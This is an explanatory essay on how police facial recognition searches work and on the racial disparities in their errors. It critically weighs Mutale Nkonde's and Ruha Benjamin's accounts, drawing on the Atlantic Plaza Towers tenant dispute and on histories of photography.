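# Facial recognition and racial disparity in policing: the accounts of Mutale Nkonde and Ruha Benjamin

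## How police search for a face by computer

Facial recognition is software that compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Police use it mainly to identify strangers. They search a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, against a large collection of photographs of people whose names they know. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many programs wrongly matched photographs of Black Americans more often than photographs of white Americans. If police facial recognition does treat Black people worse, the harm could come from the matching software, the stored photographs, the cameras, the people who check the result, or the arrest and the law around it.

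Two writers hold that the error rates are only one sign of a larger problem. In *Automated Anti-Blackness*, Mutale Nkonde (2020) uses the title phrase for racism against Black people that works through data-driven systems people assume are objective. Nkonde founded AI for the People, a nonprofit that challenges the supposed neutrality of such systems. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, for new technologies that reproduce existing inequities while seeming more objective than older forms of discrimination. Testing either account against the evidence requires some knowledge of how police get from a camera image to an arrest.

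### One search, step by step

A search starts with the *probe image*, the photograph of the unknown person. Police run it against a *gallery*, a store of photographs of known people. In the United States, a gallery commonly holds driver's licence pictures, booking photographs (mugshots) or both. Galleries range from tens of millions of images to more than 70 billion, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

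A face detector finds the face in the probe image. A feature extractor, now usually a neural network, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity so that it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Every gallery photograph has already gone through the same conversion. The network has usually never processed a picture of the people concerned. Grother and colleagues explain that it has no built-in representation of any particular person and extracts whatever in a face generally helps to tell people apart.

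Next the software compares two lists and produces a *similarity score*, which is higher when it rates the faces as more alike. One common measure is cosine similarity, which Argueta and colleagues used in their experiment. For two lists *a* and *b*, treated as vectors, the score is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The software multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

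Developers can choose their own scales, so a score can be interpreted only within the product that produced it. For one algorithm in the NIST test, a cut-off of 1.743 gave false alarms in 3 of every 10,000 searches for white men who were not in the gallery. Another algorithm needed a cut-off of about 2,180 to give the same rate. A detective who sees a high score might easily mistake it for the probability that the two photographs show the same person.

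The software then ranks the faces in the gallery by score. Some programs compare the probe image with every face. Others divide up the gallery and skip most of the comparisons, which saves time but does not by itself reduce errors, because the program must still find the most similar faces.

If the operator sets a *threshold*, the software reports only the gallery faces that score at or above it, and there may be none. Without a threshold, it returns a *candidate list* of a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces, say 50, however low their scores. Investigators with a crime-scene photograph typically work from a candidate list because they are willing to look through many faces for a lead.

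A person reviews the candidates. According to Argueta and colleagues, the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan produced 243 candidates, and the State Police examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth. If the reviewer finds a likely match, a detective receives the name as an "investigative lead". The detective may then put that person's picture into a photo lineup, usually six photographs in the United States, and ask a witness to pick out the offender. The reviewer or the witness may catch a mistaken match, but both can miss it.

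### Four uses that public debate runs together

*One-to-one checking* tests a claim of identity. A phone compares the face in front of it with the owner's stored face, and a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Each attempt involves only one comparison, so a fairly loose standard is enough. Grother and colleagues report that access-control systems are typically set to allow between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 100,000.

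In a *one-to-many search*, nobody has claimed an identity, and the software compares the probe image with every face in the gallery. A false match rate acceptable for unlocking a phone would produce far too many false matches in such a search, because each comparison is another chance of error.

In *live facial recognition*, cameras scan passers-by and software immediately compares each face with a *watchlist* of wanted people. Almost no one in the large crowd being scanned is on the watchlist, which may be short. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*, an account of an older NIST test on video, warns that this can lead to false matches. Poor image quality also makes faces in video harder to recognise, so NIST limited the galleries in that test to 48,000 people.

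*Gender classification* software guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. It does not compare the photograph with any others, so it does not identify anyone. Yet some of the best-known figures in the debate about race and facial recognition come from gender classification. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems on this task. According to Nkonde, the systems were right 99 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men and wrong on 35 percent of photographs of darker-skinned women. Nkonde describes them as facial recognition systems and asks whether they work for all people or just for white people.

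The 35 percent figure cannot be converted into the rate at which police searches identify the wrong person. Grother and colleagues object that people have widely cited the gender studies against face recognition algorithms, which those studies never evaluated. They still treat the studies as a warning, because the results showed that demographic group can greatly affect the performance of software that processes faces, and that quality varies greatly between developers. Nkonde's other main example applies more directly to police searches, because the American Civil Liberties Union tested matching by comparing pictures of members of Congress with a database of mugshots.

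### What each kind of error costs

A *false match* is a match reported between photographs of two different people. A *missed match* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold removes false matches, but it also discards true matches that had mediocre scores, perhaps because the person had aged or the light was bad. With one algorithm in the NIST test, cutting false matches to 1 in 10,000 searches meant missing half of the people who were in the gallery.

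On a phone, a missed match means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a missed match deprives investigators and victims of a lead and benefits the offender. A false match can lead police to question someone, put them in a lineup or arrest them, when their only connection to the crime may be a photograph in the gallery. The false lead can also displace the real one. A single "accuracy" figure for a racial group combines the two errors, so it doesn't show whether the group runs a higher risk of false accusation.

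Researchers also count false matches in more than one way. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return at least one match. Even when the right person is in the gallery, the software can return somebody else instead of, or alongside, the true match. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, ran searches with and without the target in the gallery and counted a wrong match as a false positive in both cases.

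### How gallery size multiplies small errors

The false match rate and the false positive identification rate can differ by a factor of millions, and the size of the gallery accounts for most of the distance between them. John Daugman of the University of Cambridge gives the derivation in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*. Let *f* be the false match rate and *N* the number of people in the gallery, and suppose that the person in the probe image is not among them. The chance that one comparison produces no false match is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *N* comparisons come out clean is (1 − *f*)^*N*. So the chance of at least one false match is

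1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which for small *f* is very close to 1 − e^(−*fN*). Daugman takes a system that makes one false match in 1,000 comparisons, respectable for a door lock. Searching a database of 200 people, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one false match. With 2,000 people the chance is 86 percent, and with 10,000 a false match is all but certain.

Police software has to be far more accurate than that. Suppose *f* is 1 in 10 million and the gallery holds 5 million people. Then *fN* = 0.5, and the chance of at least one false match is about 39 percent. If *f* is five times higher for another group of people, or 1 in 2 million, then *fN* = 2.5 and the chance is about 92 percent. Both rates are made up for illustration. The table shows the effect of the same fivefold difference in galleries of other sizes.

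| People in gallery | Chance of at least one false match, *f* = 1 in 10 million | Same chance, *f* = 1 in 2 million | Average number of false matches per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.01 against 0.05 |
| 1 million | 10% | 39% | 0.1 against 0.5 |
| 5 million | 39% | 92% | 0.5 against 2.5 |
| 50 million | 99% | nearly 100% | 5 against 25 |

In a small gallery, a fivefold gap in *f* produces almost a fivefold gap in the share of searches that return at least one false match. In a very large gallery, that gap seems to vanish because nearly every search returns a false match, whatever the person's race, but the average number of false matches still differs five to one. A study with a large gallery could therefore hide a large racial difference if it reported only the share of searches with any false match.

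Grother and colleagues calculate that an agency with a million people in its gallery needs an *f* of about 1 in 100 million if it will tolerate a false alarm in one search out of 100.

The same reasoning applies to live facial recognition, where the large number is the size of the crowd. Grother and colleagues mention soccer matches at which software compared about 21,000 spectators with a watchlist of about 50 people, which makes roughly a million comparisons. If *f* is 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one false match in the crowd would be about 10 percent. At five times that rate, it would be about 41 percent.

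The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so that one false match makes another no more likely. *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* (2024) makes the same assumption and calls the result a reasonable approximation. The assumption is not exactly true, because a blurred probe image, or a face of a common type, may score highly against many gallery faces at once. False matches then cluster in fewer searches, and for a given average *f* the formula overstates how many searches contain at least one. The average number of false matches per search, *fN*, does not depend on independence. The formula also uses a single *f* for the whole gallery, although strangers of the same sex, age and origin resemble each other more than strangers picked at random. Some products do not follow the formula at all. In the NIST test, algorithms from several developers,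 including Aware and Toshiba, had false positive identification rates that barely changed with gallery size.

A more serious question is whether the formula describes what detectives do, since it assumes that a search returns only faces scoring above a threshold. When police ask for a fixed list of 50 candidates instead, every search for someone who is not in the database returns 50 wrong faces, so the false positive identification rate is 100 percent for every racial group. Grother and colleagues conclude that group differences in the software's false positives are then "immaterial", and that the human reviewer's response is what counts.

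That is right about the number of wrong faces on the list, but it probably understates the risk. If *f* is higher for Black faces at a given threshold, a list drawn up for a Black suspect is more likely to include a stranger who scores as high as a true match would, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Grother and colleagues themselves note that a reviewer who can see the scores will see higher ones for Black women. Larger galleries also make high-scoring strangers more likely. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Pangelinan and colleagues in which strangers' scores rose as the gallery grew, while the scores of true matches hardly changed.

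### Skin tone, race and ethnicity

Studies of racial disparity may measure skin tone, race or ethnicity. Skin tone is a physical property that researchers can measure with an instrument or judge from a photograph, although lighting and camera settings affect how it appears. Race is a social category that people report themselves or someone else records for them. Ethnicity usually refers to shared ancestry, language or culture. American forms long asked about Hispanic or Latino ethnicity separately from race, while British official statistics use "ethnicity" for categories such as Black, Asian and white. Two people whom police record as Black can differ widely in skin tone, and many people of South Asian descent have darker skin than many Black Americans.

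How a study groups people usually depends on the information that came with its photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru compared lighter with darker skin. Grother and colleagues had race labels for their American mugshots, but only country of birth for their visa, immigration and border photographs. They used country of birth as a rough stand-in for race in 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They also describe a laboratory study in which Cook and colleagues recorded the skin reflectance and self-identified race of 525 adult volunteers.

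A gap between racial groups therefore does not show that dark skin caused it. Groups also differ on average in face shape, in the cameras that photographed them, and in how many of their faces the developer used for training. Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating it from photographs would take another algorithm that might have demographic errors of its own. They did find high false match rates for people born in East Asia as well as for people born in West and East Africa, which counts against skin tone as the whole explanation.

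## Mutale Nkonde on facial recognition in a Brooklyn housing complex

Nkonde developed the idea of automated anti-Blackness from a dispute between tenants and their landlord. The landlord wanted to use facial recognition to open the front door, and no police force was involved. Nkonde connects the case to policing by forecasting what such a system could become.

### The dispute at Atlantic Plaza Towers

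Atlantic Plaza Towers has 718 apartments in two buildings in Brownsville, a Brooklyn neighbourhood with a poverty rate of about 40 percent. By Nkonde's figures, 90 percent of the tenants are people of colour. Nkonde calls the apartments rent-controlled, but McElroy, in *Disruption at the Doorstep*, calls them rent-stabilised, which is a separate New York system for limiting rents. The Nelson Management Group, which manages 13 buildings in the city, bought the complex in 2006.

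In July 2018 Nelson asked the state for permission to install facial recognition at the entrances, according to Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*. The system, made by a Kansas company called StoneLock, would have replaced electronic key fobs. A tenant would look at a camera, and the software would search for the face in a small database of approved people, which is a one-to-many search.

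Nelson was not open about the plan. According to Amnesty International, only some of the tenants learned of it that autumn, through chaotic mail delivery during building work. One October morning five of them, all Black women, went to a lobby to tell their neighbours. Nelson sent the women colour stills from the lobby cameras, marked with their apartment numbers, and letters warning, with no basis in law, that they could be fined for loitering. At a tenants' meeting in November 2019, Nkonde heard that managers also used camera pictures to fine people for small breaches such as not separating their recycling, which Nkonde says is illegal in New York State.

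None of those cameras had facial recognition. Somebody at Nelson had evidently worked out which apartment each woman lived in, perhaps from the photographs that tenants had to supply to get their key fobs. The documented harm at Atlantic Plaza therefore came from ordinary cameras and the people watching them. Facial recognition would have made it practical to do the same work for every tenant every day. Nelson's past behavior gave the tenants good reason to expect that, but the system never ran, so nobody can say how it would have performed or how Nelson would have used it.

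Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers, two of the tenant association's floor captains, led the campaign. In April 2019 Brooklyn Legal Services filed a challenge with the state housing agency on behalf of 130 residents, and by November Nelson had dropped the plan. Rogers later told Gizmodo that the tenants had found no law against the plan, so they went after the landlord's reputation instead.

Nkonde also credits bad publicity, and lists the withdrawal as the first policy change and new legislation as the second. But Congresswoman Yvette Clarke had introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act in July 2019, some months before Nelson gave up, so the prospect of legislation may also have influenced the decision. Nkonde was part of the team that brought Clarke's bill to the House, and so writes about the campaign as an ally.

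### From the front door to the police

According to Nkonde, the law hardly regulated biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan), so building managers could argue that the door system should take criminal history into account and search a database of mugshots. A false match could then lock an innocent tenant out, or lead to an unjust detention if the managers also worked with the police.

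Nkonde does not report that Nelson planned any such search, but it would matter because false matches become more likely as the number of faces searched grows. McElroy puts the number of faces in the proposed system at nearly 5,000. At the made-up rate used earlier, one false match in 10 million comparisons, a stranger at the door would match some tenant about once in 2,000 attempts. If the software also checked each tenant against a million mugshots, the chance of a false match on entry would be about 10 percent. If the false-match rate were five times as high, that chance would be 39 percent. Because resemblances between faces last, the same tenants would probably be stopped again and again.

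Information can also flow from the building to the police. In a court statement included in McElroy's essay *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (2023), one tenant feared that outsiders would obtain residents' face data and put them in "perpetual police lineups". That is a fair description of being in a gallery, the set of photographs compared with a suspect's image in every search. The New York Police Department (NYPD) states in its policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) that it compares probe images with arrest and parole photographs. By that account, its gallery does not include a landlord's list of tenants.

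Police have, however, gained access to cameras in public housing. Groz (2025), in *Five Unanswered Questions About Eric Adams's Expanded Surveillance at NYC Public Housing*, reported that the NYPD was using a free broadband programme to connect housing authority cameras to its surveillance system. Officers could watch live without asking the authority. The department linked the first development on August 6, 2025, and planned to reach 20 by the end of the year. When Groz asked whether police would use facial recognition on the footage, a spokesman replied, "I don't have an answer to that."

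At a later hearing on the programme, a witness described a client who had been labelled a gang member because live cameras showed the client with friends and relatives, according to New York Focus' *NYPD Plans Massive Expansion of Real-Time Surveillance in NYCHA Housing* (2025). If that account is right, Nkonde was correct to expect surveillance at home to feed into policing, although, as with the leaflets in the lobby, the surveillance did not require facial recognition.

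### The lantern law

Nkonde's argument begins in 1713, when New York required any enslaved person over 14 to carry a lantern at night so that white people could see them. Nkonde compares the lantern, which was modern technology at the time, with the cameras proposed for Brownsville. In both cases, Nkonde writes, people in power associated Black people with crime and used a device to keep them in view. The wider history comes from Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015), a study of the surveillance of Black people from slavery onwards.

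The comparison has an obvious weakness because the lantern law explicitly singled out enslaved people, whereas Nelson's system would have scanned every tenant. The best reply is that Nelson chose the building, and a rule covering everyone in a building falls mainly on Black people if the building is mostly Black. McElroy reports that many tenants asked why Nelson was trying the product in Brownsville when it had properties in richer areas. This is better evidence of who would have been surveilled than of what Nelson believed. The closest thing to a stated motive is the promise in a notice to keep keys away from "the wrong people", which a landlord might make about any building.

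Nkonde takes the term "anti-Blackness" from the sociologist Michael P. Jeffries, who defined it in the *Boston Globe* in 2014. (Her endnote is correct, but the body of the essay calls him Jefferson and the newspaper the *Washington Post*.) Jeffries's definition covers the debasement of Black humanity, the denial of Black people's right to exist, and "utter indifference" to their suffering. Indifference matters to the rest of her argument because a company can be indifferent to people without intending to harm them.

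### Opinions written into code

Following the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, Nkonde argues that algorithms are "opinions written into code", because developers choose which inputs to use and how much weight to give each one. Nkonde infers that facial recognition systems "see" through the eyes of their creators. As evidence, Nkonde reports that Google's artificial intelligence research team had one Black member and Facebook's had none.

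Knowing who was on a programming team does not show that anyone's prejudice reached the code, or that a different team would have written something better. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between programmers and bias in their code. They had about 400 engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. One randomly chosen group received sound training data. The rest received data with realistic gaps in who had been sampled, and some of them also got a reminder about bias or a short technical guide to correcting it.

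Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, tended to make the same errors, so averaging across groups improved the predictions.

The experiment isn't decisive evidence against Nkonde. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and the task had nothing to do with faces. More importantly, Cowgill and colleagues supplied the training data themselves. At a company, the developers decide what data to collect, whose faces to test on and when the product is good enough to sell. An all-white team's blind spots would be most likely to show in those decisions. O'Neil's point about choices still holds, but Nkonde doesn't give evidence for the stronger claim that code takes on the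 prejudices of the people who write it.

Nkonde argues that automated racism is worse than the ordinary kind because people assume data-driven decisions are objective. A tenant can dispute a guard's word, but a tenant flagged by a computer has to persuade the guard that the computer is wrong. Nkonde adds that intellectual property law makes this harder by preventing officials who spend public money on the algorithms from examining them. The Atlantic Plaza case can't test the claim about assumed objectivity, because the system never ran and the tenants who fought it plainly did not think it objective. Better evidence would come from police reviewers and detectives, who act on facial recognition search results.

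### Two numbers that do not fit

Nkonde relies on two tests for evidence of racial error. One is the gender classification study, which gives no error rate for identification. McElroy also treats gender classification errors as identification errors when arguing that door systems would fail tenants of colour. Neither test covered StoneLock's product, which scanned faces in near-infrared light, while the tests used ordinary photographs and other companies' software.

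When the essay appeared, better evidence was already available from Grother and colleagues, who had measured recognition itself and found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black people. Nkonde was therefore right about the direction of the gap but should not have used the 35 percent figure to measure it.

In the other test, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Nkonde reports that nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. The 40 percent is their share of the false matches, not the rate at which they were misidentified. If the test covered all 535 members, the software falsely matched about 11 of 107 members of colour (10 percent) and 17 of 428 white members (4 percent). The rate was about two and a half times as high for members of colour,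 which is a serious gap. Nkonde goes on to describe the result as the misidentification of Black men and women, but the figure covers all people of colour.

In 2021 Nkonde repeated the number in a different form, telling CNN that facial recognition used by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft was "40% inaccurate when identifying Black people". ABC 17 News republished the article as *People of color have a new enemy*, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center repeated the quotation on its website. Neither test supports this claim. The ACLU tested only Amazon's product. The gender study included IBM and Microsoft, but it did not test identification, and its worst results were for darker-skinned women rather than for Black people in general.

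Nkonde was talking about systems that check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit. The software compares applicants with their own documents, and an honest person can look like a fraud if it misses a match. The ACLU had counted a different error, false matches.

In Nkonde's defence, her argument requires only that error rates differ by race, and the same CNN article reports a federal finding that algorithms falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. The inflated number may even weaken her case, because anyone who used software that got 40 percent of Black people wrong would soon stop trusting it. Nkonde worries about misplaced trust, which is more likely when the software is nearly always right.

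### Why "bias" is too weak a word

Nkonde objects that "bias" does not capture how people turn these technologies against African American communities and repeat older patterns of racism. Calling the problem bias makes it sound like an error that engineers could correct with more data. As an example of where collecting more data can lead, Nkonde cites Atlanta, where a Google contractor reportedly offered Black homeless men $5 gift cards to scan their faces. Such scans could diversify the training data and narrow the gap in error rates while still exploiting Black people, and Nkonde calls the practice "deeply unethical".

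This is probably the most persuasive part of the essay because it doesn't depend on any error rate. A perfectly accurate camera would have worked just as well for issuing fines over recycling.

However, the broader term covers both a landlord who deliberately watches Black tenants and a developer who never checked how the product handled dark skin, and those call for different remedies. It also fits some cases poorly. Knickerbocker Village, an affordable housing complex in Manhattan, installed facial recognition in 2013 or 2014, and about 70 percent of its tenants are Asian. One tenant told the city council that people had to line up and dance in front of the cameras to make the doors open. Nkonde could reply that anti-Blackness refers to the history that such surveillance grew out of, and that other groups can be caught up in it. That is a reasonable historical claim, but error rates alone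 can't establish it.

### Design justice and the three recommendations

Nkonde's remedy draws on design justice, a theory developed by the communications scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. Under this theory, the people affected by a system are central to its design, and the system is judged by its impact, whatever its makers intended. Nkonde combines design justice with co-creation, a method described by Katerina Cizek and colleagues at MIT, in which communities help make decisions that companies or officials would otherwise make alone.

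Nkonde writes that both frameworks worked extremely well at Atlantic Plaza. This is generous, since the tenants did not redesign anything. They organised, went to the press, filed a legal challenge and stopped the project. But Nkonde means making policy together as well as products, and her description fits the policy work better. The tenants worked with experts, and their stories helped to produce legislation. Moran (2020), in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition*, writes that it helped to have data scientists explain the technology's errors, and thinks officials would benefit from the same lessons.

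The essay ends with three recommendations for housing in New York:

- Companies selling algorithmic systems to government should regularly assess them for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination. If a facial recognition system has any discriminatory impact, the New York City Housing Authority should ban the technology from its properties.
- The authority should set up an Office of Science and Technology, staffed by public interest technologists, to oversee new technology.
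- The city should enforce a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public housing while an independent group, including residents, investigates emails about its use going back to 2009.

None of these three recommendations would have stopped Nelson, because they concern government suppliers or public housing and, as Nkonde says, Atlantic Plaza Towers is not public housing. The first is also milder than the citywide ban the tenants asked for. Nkonde would ban the technology only in public housing, and only after an assessment had found discrimination. A system with equal error rates might pass, and managers could then use it to fine everybody. Nkonde wants affected people to lead, so it is odd that she asks for less than the tenants did. She does end by calling for privacy laws covering all uses of biometric data in public life, which would go further.

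### Housing and the law since 2020

Congress has not passed the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act. The 2019 bill failed, and its sponsors tried again in 2021 (Biometric Update, *Renewed attempt to ban biometric monitoring in public housing*). The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) announced a third attempt on April 29, 2025. It would ban facial and other biometric recognition in most public housing that receives federal money, and require the Department of Housing and Urban Development to tell Congress how the technology affects tenants. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Financial Services, and wtfvote.us lists no later action (*No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025*, 2025).

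HUD has left most decisions about facial recognition to local housing agencies. In a 2023 letter, it advised them to balance security against privacy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the letter gave no specific direction on, for example, sharing data with the police. For the GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), auditors interviewed ten public housing agencies, which are not a representative sample of the country's roughly 3,300. All ten thought the technology could improve safety, mainly by keeping unauthorised people out, but all ten also wanted more guidance. Six were unsure how to obtain tenants' consent. HUD said it had no plans to issue further guidance.

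In New York City, Councilmember Pierina Sanchez sponsored a bill to stop the owners of apartment buildings, including private landlords like Nelson, from using biometric recognition to identify tenants or their guests. The bill had 27 sponsors, a majority of the 51-member Council, but lapsed at the end of the session, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 425* (2024). Sanchez introduced it again in January 2026. By August, a Council majority and the mayor's administration supported a separate ban for shops and venues, but neither supported Sanchez's companion bill, Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

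Landlords have meanwhile kept installing the technology. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, found 182 apartments on StreetEasy, all rented since 2021, whose listings advertised facial recognition as a security feature. Guerrero writes that the owners of Knickerbocker Village and Taino Towers, a complex in East Harlem, backed down after tenants resisted. But McElroy, who has researched both complexes, reported in 2023 that the systems were installed and that Knickerbocker's tenants had failed to get theirs removed. McElroy's account is more detailed, though the owners could have changed course since then.

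Guerrero found that most of the known installations are in expensive buildings, where landlords market facial recognition as a convenience. This does not fit well with the idea that surveillance is aimed at poor Black tenants. McElroy told Guerrero that there are very likely more cases in poorer areas, but the city does not require landlords to register these systems, so nobody knows how many there are.

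## Ruha Benjamin on the New Jim Code and unequal exposure

Nkonde's argument grew out of one housing complex, whereas *Race after Technology* (Benjamin, 2019) covers soap dispensers, beauty contests, hiring software and police cameras, and gives facial recognition only part of one chapter. Benjamin's interest in surveillance predates most of these products. As a child she lived for a time off Crenshaw Boulevard in Los Angeles, where police lined boys up for pat-downs and flew helicopters low enough to shake the roof. She writes in the preface that the monitoring continues in the age of big data, but "without the audible rumble of helicopters".

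### What the New Jim Code means

Benjamin counts a technology as part of the New Jim Code only if it reproduces an existing inequity and people promote and perceive it as "more objective or progressive" than the discrimination of an earlier era. An employer who openly refuses to hire Black applicants meets only the first condition.

The term "New Jim Code" adapts the title of *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book on the American prison system. Jim Crow was a character in an 1832 minstrel show that mocked Black people, and the name later stood for legal segregation in the South. Alexander argues that prisons and criminal records now have much of the effect that segregation laws once had. Landlords and employers may no longer turn people away for being Black, but they may often turn them away for having a criminal record. Because Black people are much more likely to have one, this can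 exclude them disproportionately without anyone mentioning race.

Benjamin asks what happens when software absorbs labels of this kind. One of her examples is a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google linked Black-sounding names with arrest records much more often than it did white-sounding names. According to the explanation Benjamin quotes, the system learned from some past users' racially skewed clicks on advertisements and fed their preferences back to everyone else.

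Benjamin departs from Alexander by including examples that classify people by race openly, whereas Alexander describes a system whose defenders claim not to see race. NTech Lab, a Russian company, advertised software that guesses ethnicity from a face, and customers may trust the guess because it looks like a measurement. Trust in such apparent measurements has a long history. Benjamin cites the historian Khalil Muhammad, who describes how nineteenth-century writers used crime statistics to make a supposedly impartial case for white superiority.

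### Four forms, and race as a technology

Benjamin gives each form of the New Jim Code its own chapter. *Engineered inequity* covers designs that actively amplify racial hierarchies. Her example is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by a machine-learning program. The developers trained the program on photographs labelled for features such as wrinkles, symmetry and skin colour. *The Ghost in the Machine*, The Nation's review of her book, reports that thousands of people entered and the program chose only six winners who weren't white. The review does not give the racial mix of the entrants, which makes that number harder to interpret.

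*Default discrimination* covers designs that ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In 2013 a Black woman tweeted that Google Maps had told her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", which was how she knew no Black engineers worked there. Another review, Radical Philosophy's *Discriminatory data*, explains that the software had read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. Benjamin suggests treating such glitches as "a form of evidence" about how a system normally operates.

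Benjamin uses the term *coded exposure* to describe how technologies fail to detect Black people in some settings and subject them to too much surveillance in others. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the gender classification study, once worked with face software that detected her face only when she put on a white mask.

*Technological benevolence* describes products that are sold as remedies for bias or injustice but deepen it. In a talk published as Data & Society's *Race After Technology*, Benjamin criticises Promise, a start-up backed by Jay-Z that offers an alternative to jail for people awaiting trial. Promise tracks them by app and GPS, which she says makes it easier to lock them up again. This tracking leaves people better off if they would otherwise be in jail, but worse off if a judge would have released them without conditions.

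The forms of the New Jim Code overlap. The African American Intellectual History Society's review *Race After Technology* describes a British passport system that rejected a Black woman's photograph because it misclassified her closed mouth as open. The review calls this "a perfect example" of engineered inequity. If the developers never tested the system on enough Black faces, the case sounds more like default discrimination.

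Benjamin also claims that race is a technology. She uses "technology" to mean any device, physical or symbolic, that people make for a purpose. Over hundreds of years, people developed racial categories, wrote them into law and used them to divide populations and justify treating them unequally. In her account, Americans used race to reconcile declaring all men equal with holding millions of people in slavery.

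That claim is a way of reading history, so no experiment could settle it. It still matters in practice, because if race already works as a sorting tool, deleting it from a program's inputs will not necessarily delete it from the results. Benjamin also describes a case of mistaken identity that did not depend on face software. In Ferguson, Missouri, in 2009, officers wrongly identified Henry Davis as having an outstanding warrant, beat him, and had him charged with property damage for bleeding on their uniforms. Police misidentified people long before they had facial recognition, so a fair measure of its harm has to compare it with police work done without it.

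### Film, flash and webcams

The chapter on coded exposure begins its history with Kodak's Shirley cards. From the 1950s to the 1990s, these cards showed a white woman whose skin the industry used as the reference for correct exposure, so darker-skinned people came out underexposed. A photographer could add light when photographing a Black person alone, but that worked badly when people with different skin tones shared the frame.

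School desegregation made the fault obvious, because yearbook photographs showed Black and white children together. Black parents complained that their children's features were blurred. According to Benjamin, the industry did not fully take notice until companies that sold chocolate and wooden furniture complained that photographs did not show the shades of their products. Competition in Asian markets then pushed Kodak to follow its rival Fuji in making cards with other models. A Kodak card from 1996 shows women of several races.

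This is good evidence that a technical standard can depend on whose complaints a company takes seriously. Kodak could evidently have made the change earlier. The history also suggests one way for errors to arise in modern software, since an underexposed face gives a program less detail to work with, but it doesn't show how often that software misidentifies anyone.

Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, and South Africa's apartheid government used it to get clearer pictures of Black citizens for their passbooks. A Black person caught in an urban area without a passbook could face a fine, prison or deportation from the area. In the United States, the photographer Ken Williams and the chemist Caroline Hunter led fellow Polaroid workers in a protest. One of their flyers read "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds". The company first tried to improve conditions for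 its Black employees in South Africa, but the activists kept up the pressure for seven years, until Polaroid left the country.

Apartheid was openly racist, so the passbook system doesn't fit the second half of Benjamin's definition. It is still her best historical example of a technical improvement that served oppression, because the camera recorded dark skin better and the state used the pictures to control people. It is less clear how much the camera added, since the government would presumably have issued passbooks with worse photographs if it had to.

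Benjamin also discusses a 2009 video in which Hewlett-Packard's MediaSmart camera turned to follow a white face but stopped when a person with dark skin entered the frame. HP replied that its software had trouble recognising facial features in low light. Benjamin sees the same bias in the camera as in the Shirley card. Both explanations could be true. Dark skin reflects less light, so software that relies on contrast will fail on it sooner as the light dims. A company that tests its camera on enough dark-skinned people in ordinary rooms will probably discover this before its customers do, but the video doesn't show what testing HP did.

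Benjamin argues that such failures are avoidable, and cites a phone that the Chinese company Tecno Mobile designed for sub-Saharan Africa and advertised for its low-light pictures of dark skin. The advertisement is weak evidence of the phone's quality, but it shows that a company with many Black customers had a reason to work on the problem.

### Watched too much and recognised too poorly

Benjamin writes that the humour of the HP video "turns deadly" once police use similar software. Drawing on a Georgetown Law study of police databases, she argues that these databases contain a disproportionate number of Black faces and that the software is especially bad at recognising them.

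A simple product shows why the combination matters. Take an innocent person, and let *p* be the chance that the person is in the gallery, *s* the number of searches for suspects of roughly similar appearance, and *f* the chance of a false match in each comparison. The expected number of false matches for that person is

*p* × *s* × *f*.

Suppose Black residents of a city are twice as likely as white residents to be in the gallery, and *f* is five times as high for them. If *s* is the same for both groups, a Black resident can expect ten times as many false matches. If police also run twice as many searches for Black suspects, the multiple is twenty. These multiples are invented, but they show how moderate differences at separate stages could produce a large one. Equalising *f* would leave the other differences in place.

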